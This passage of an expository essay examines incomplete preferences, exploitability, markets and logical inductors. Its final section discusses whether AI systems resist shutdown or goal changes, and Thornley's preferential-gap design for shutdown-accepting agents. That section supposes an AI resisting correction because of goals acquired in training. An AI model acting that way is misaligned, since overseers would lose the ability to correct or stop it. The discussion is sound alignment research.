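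If offers of pepperoni were three times as common as offers of anchovy, David would lose by always giving way. The contract can then have him give way at random, only a third of the time. The share of anchovy pizzas stays the same, some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and both men gain.

The contract amounts to a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these in its preferences has a reason to fill them, and that only a utility maximizer has no such reason. They acknowledge the argument needs more work if the members disagree about which offers are likely, or if the value of an option changes over time.

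The waste in this example comes from the veto rule, which ignores later trades. An agent that expects an offer of anchovy followed by one of pepperoni can accept both, because it prefers pepperoni to the mushroom it started with. If it is unsure which offers will come, it can choose a plan at the start that covers all of them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves several theorems about the invulnerability of agents with gaps and rejects the claim that gaps lead to strictly dominated strategies.

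A commenter on Petersen's post objected that this only moves all the trammelling to the first time step. Trammelling happens when an agent's choices gradually commit it to acting as if its preferences were complete. The objection has some force, since an agent that sticks to a plan behaves as if it ranked the options in that plan. But the ranking covers only the trades the agent foresaw, and the agent might have chosen differently if it had expected other offers. Some utility function may therefore describe the agent in each situation, without the same one describing it in all of them.

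### Markets without a single utility function

Markets also show a difference between avoiding exploitation and maximizing utility. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* traces this to an extra assumption, that a system doesn't pass up guaranteed gains. Suppose a system refuses to give a mushroom for a pepper and also refuses to give a pepper for two mushrooms. It loses nothing, but accepting both trades would have gained it a mushroom. A maximizer with a steady exchange rate between the two goods would have accepted at least one.

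A market's exchange rate depends on who owns what. In the dialogue, a trader called Alice has a utility function that leads her to spend two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and one-third on mushrooms. Suppose another trader, Bob, does the reverse, and there are as many peppers as mushrooms. A pepper trades for almost two mushrooms when Alice owns nearly everything, but for about half a mushroom when Bob does. The total stock of goods is the same in both cases, so no single utility function of the totals can produce both rates.

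Still, no outsider can take this market through a cycle of trades that leaves it with fewer goods. Once Alice and Bob have made every trade they want with each other, they accept an outside offer only if neither of them loses by it, and with fewer goods to share, at least one of them would be worse off.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts also applies here. If Alice and Bob could both gain from a contract that gave their market a single utility function, a third party could charge a fee for arranging it. They ask economists who think real markets have no such function why they haven't grown rich by arranging these contracts. One answer is that contracts are expensive to write and enforce, and traders often disagree about what will happen, so these gains can go unclaimed for a long time.

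Logical inductors have a similar structure. Every logical inductor's prices, which no polynomial-time trader exploits, are the prices of some market that contains all such traders. In this market, each trader has a limited budget and a small enough share of the money, and one extra trader takes the opposite side of every order they place, so supply equals demand at the given prices. The extra trader loses only what the others win, and their combined winnings are limited, so it never goes bankrupt if it starts with a large enough finite budget. If one of the polynomial-time traders could exploit the prices, the extra trader would eventually go bankrupt.

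Decision theorists had reached a related picture without markets. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a standard list of axioms. A set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, then represents the agent's preferences. In effect, the agent prefers one option to another when every expected utility in the set ranks it higher.

### Adversaries with limited computing power

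An inconsistency costs an agent a lot of money only if someone can repeatedly find it and trade on it. A bookmaker who keeps quoting 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain will soon go out of business. But nobody could trade on the stock forecasts, and fast traders can't keep finding a logical inductor's contradictions.

Some inconsistencies persist even under strong competition. A company board that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even when each member's ranking is consistent. Companies still make decisions this way, perhaps because rivals can rarely offer a board the whole cycle of trades, or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk of exploitation.

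Removing every inconsistency also gives limited protection. A coherent agent can still lose money to a fraudster who gives it false information or to a skilled investor who has better information, as the forecaster who always said 0.99 lost money to Skeptic. Searching for contradictions also takes computing time that the agent might better spend improving its forecasts. The risk of exploitation therefore gives an agent reason to act like an expected-utility maximizer mainly in trades that it meets often and that others understand well enough to profit from.

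Stronger adversaries can exploit more mistakes. The price of 0.1 for a distant digit of π, for example, is safe only until some bettor can calculate the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their definition works for other time limits. If traders get only about *n*² steps on day *n*, the inductor is less capable but can run faster. If traders get more time, the prices must reflect more patterns and will generally take longer to compute.

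But adversaries with more computing power can only force a program to remove the contradictions they can find and to forecast better on the questions they can answer. They can't force it to be fully coherent about arithmetic, because by Gödel's theorem no program is. An agent can remove contradictions and improve its forecasts without starting from expected utility. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that BRIAs are not based on maximizing expected utility, though they maximize it where feasible.

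### Resistance to correction

Expected-utility maximization alone does not imply that an AI system will resist being shut down or given new goals, although people who expect advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility often predict that they will. Any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the agent's whole history. Even the agent that pays to go from B to A to C and back to B may value having each of them at a particular time. Predicting resistance requires a further assumption about what the agent wants, for example that it wants results it can't bring about once it is switched off.

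Some maximizers have a reason to accept correction. Suppose an assistant thinks a hotel booking has a 60% chance of being worth 30 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If it books at once, the expected value is 10. If it asks first, the expected value is 18, because the user will turn down a bad booking. This reason disappears once the assistant is sure the booking is good, and it weakens if the assistant thinks the user often misjudges bookings.

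The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. If the agent were merely indifferent between shutting down and continuing, a slightly better prospect from continuing would give it a reason to block the button. With a preferential gap, a small improvement to either option still leaves it without a preference, so it has no reason to spend resources preventing or causing the button press. It can still do useful work because it can prefer some outcomes to others when they involve the same running time.

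If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent has a reason to fill the gap. They conclude that nobody can use incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept shutdown unless someone finds a way around their argument. Petersen's theorems are meant to provide one. Even if they succeed, developers would have to train an agent with the right gaps, and the gaps would have to survive the agent's choice of a plan at the first step. The argument from exploitation doesn't prove that capable agents must resist correction, but an agent could still resist because of goals it acquired in training.
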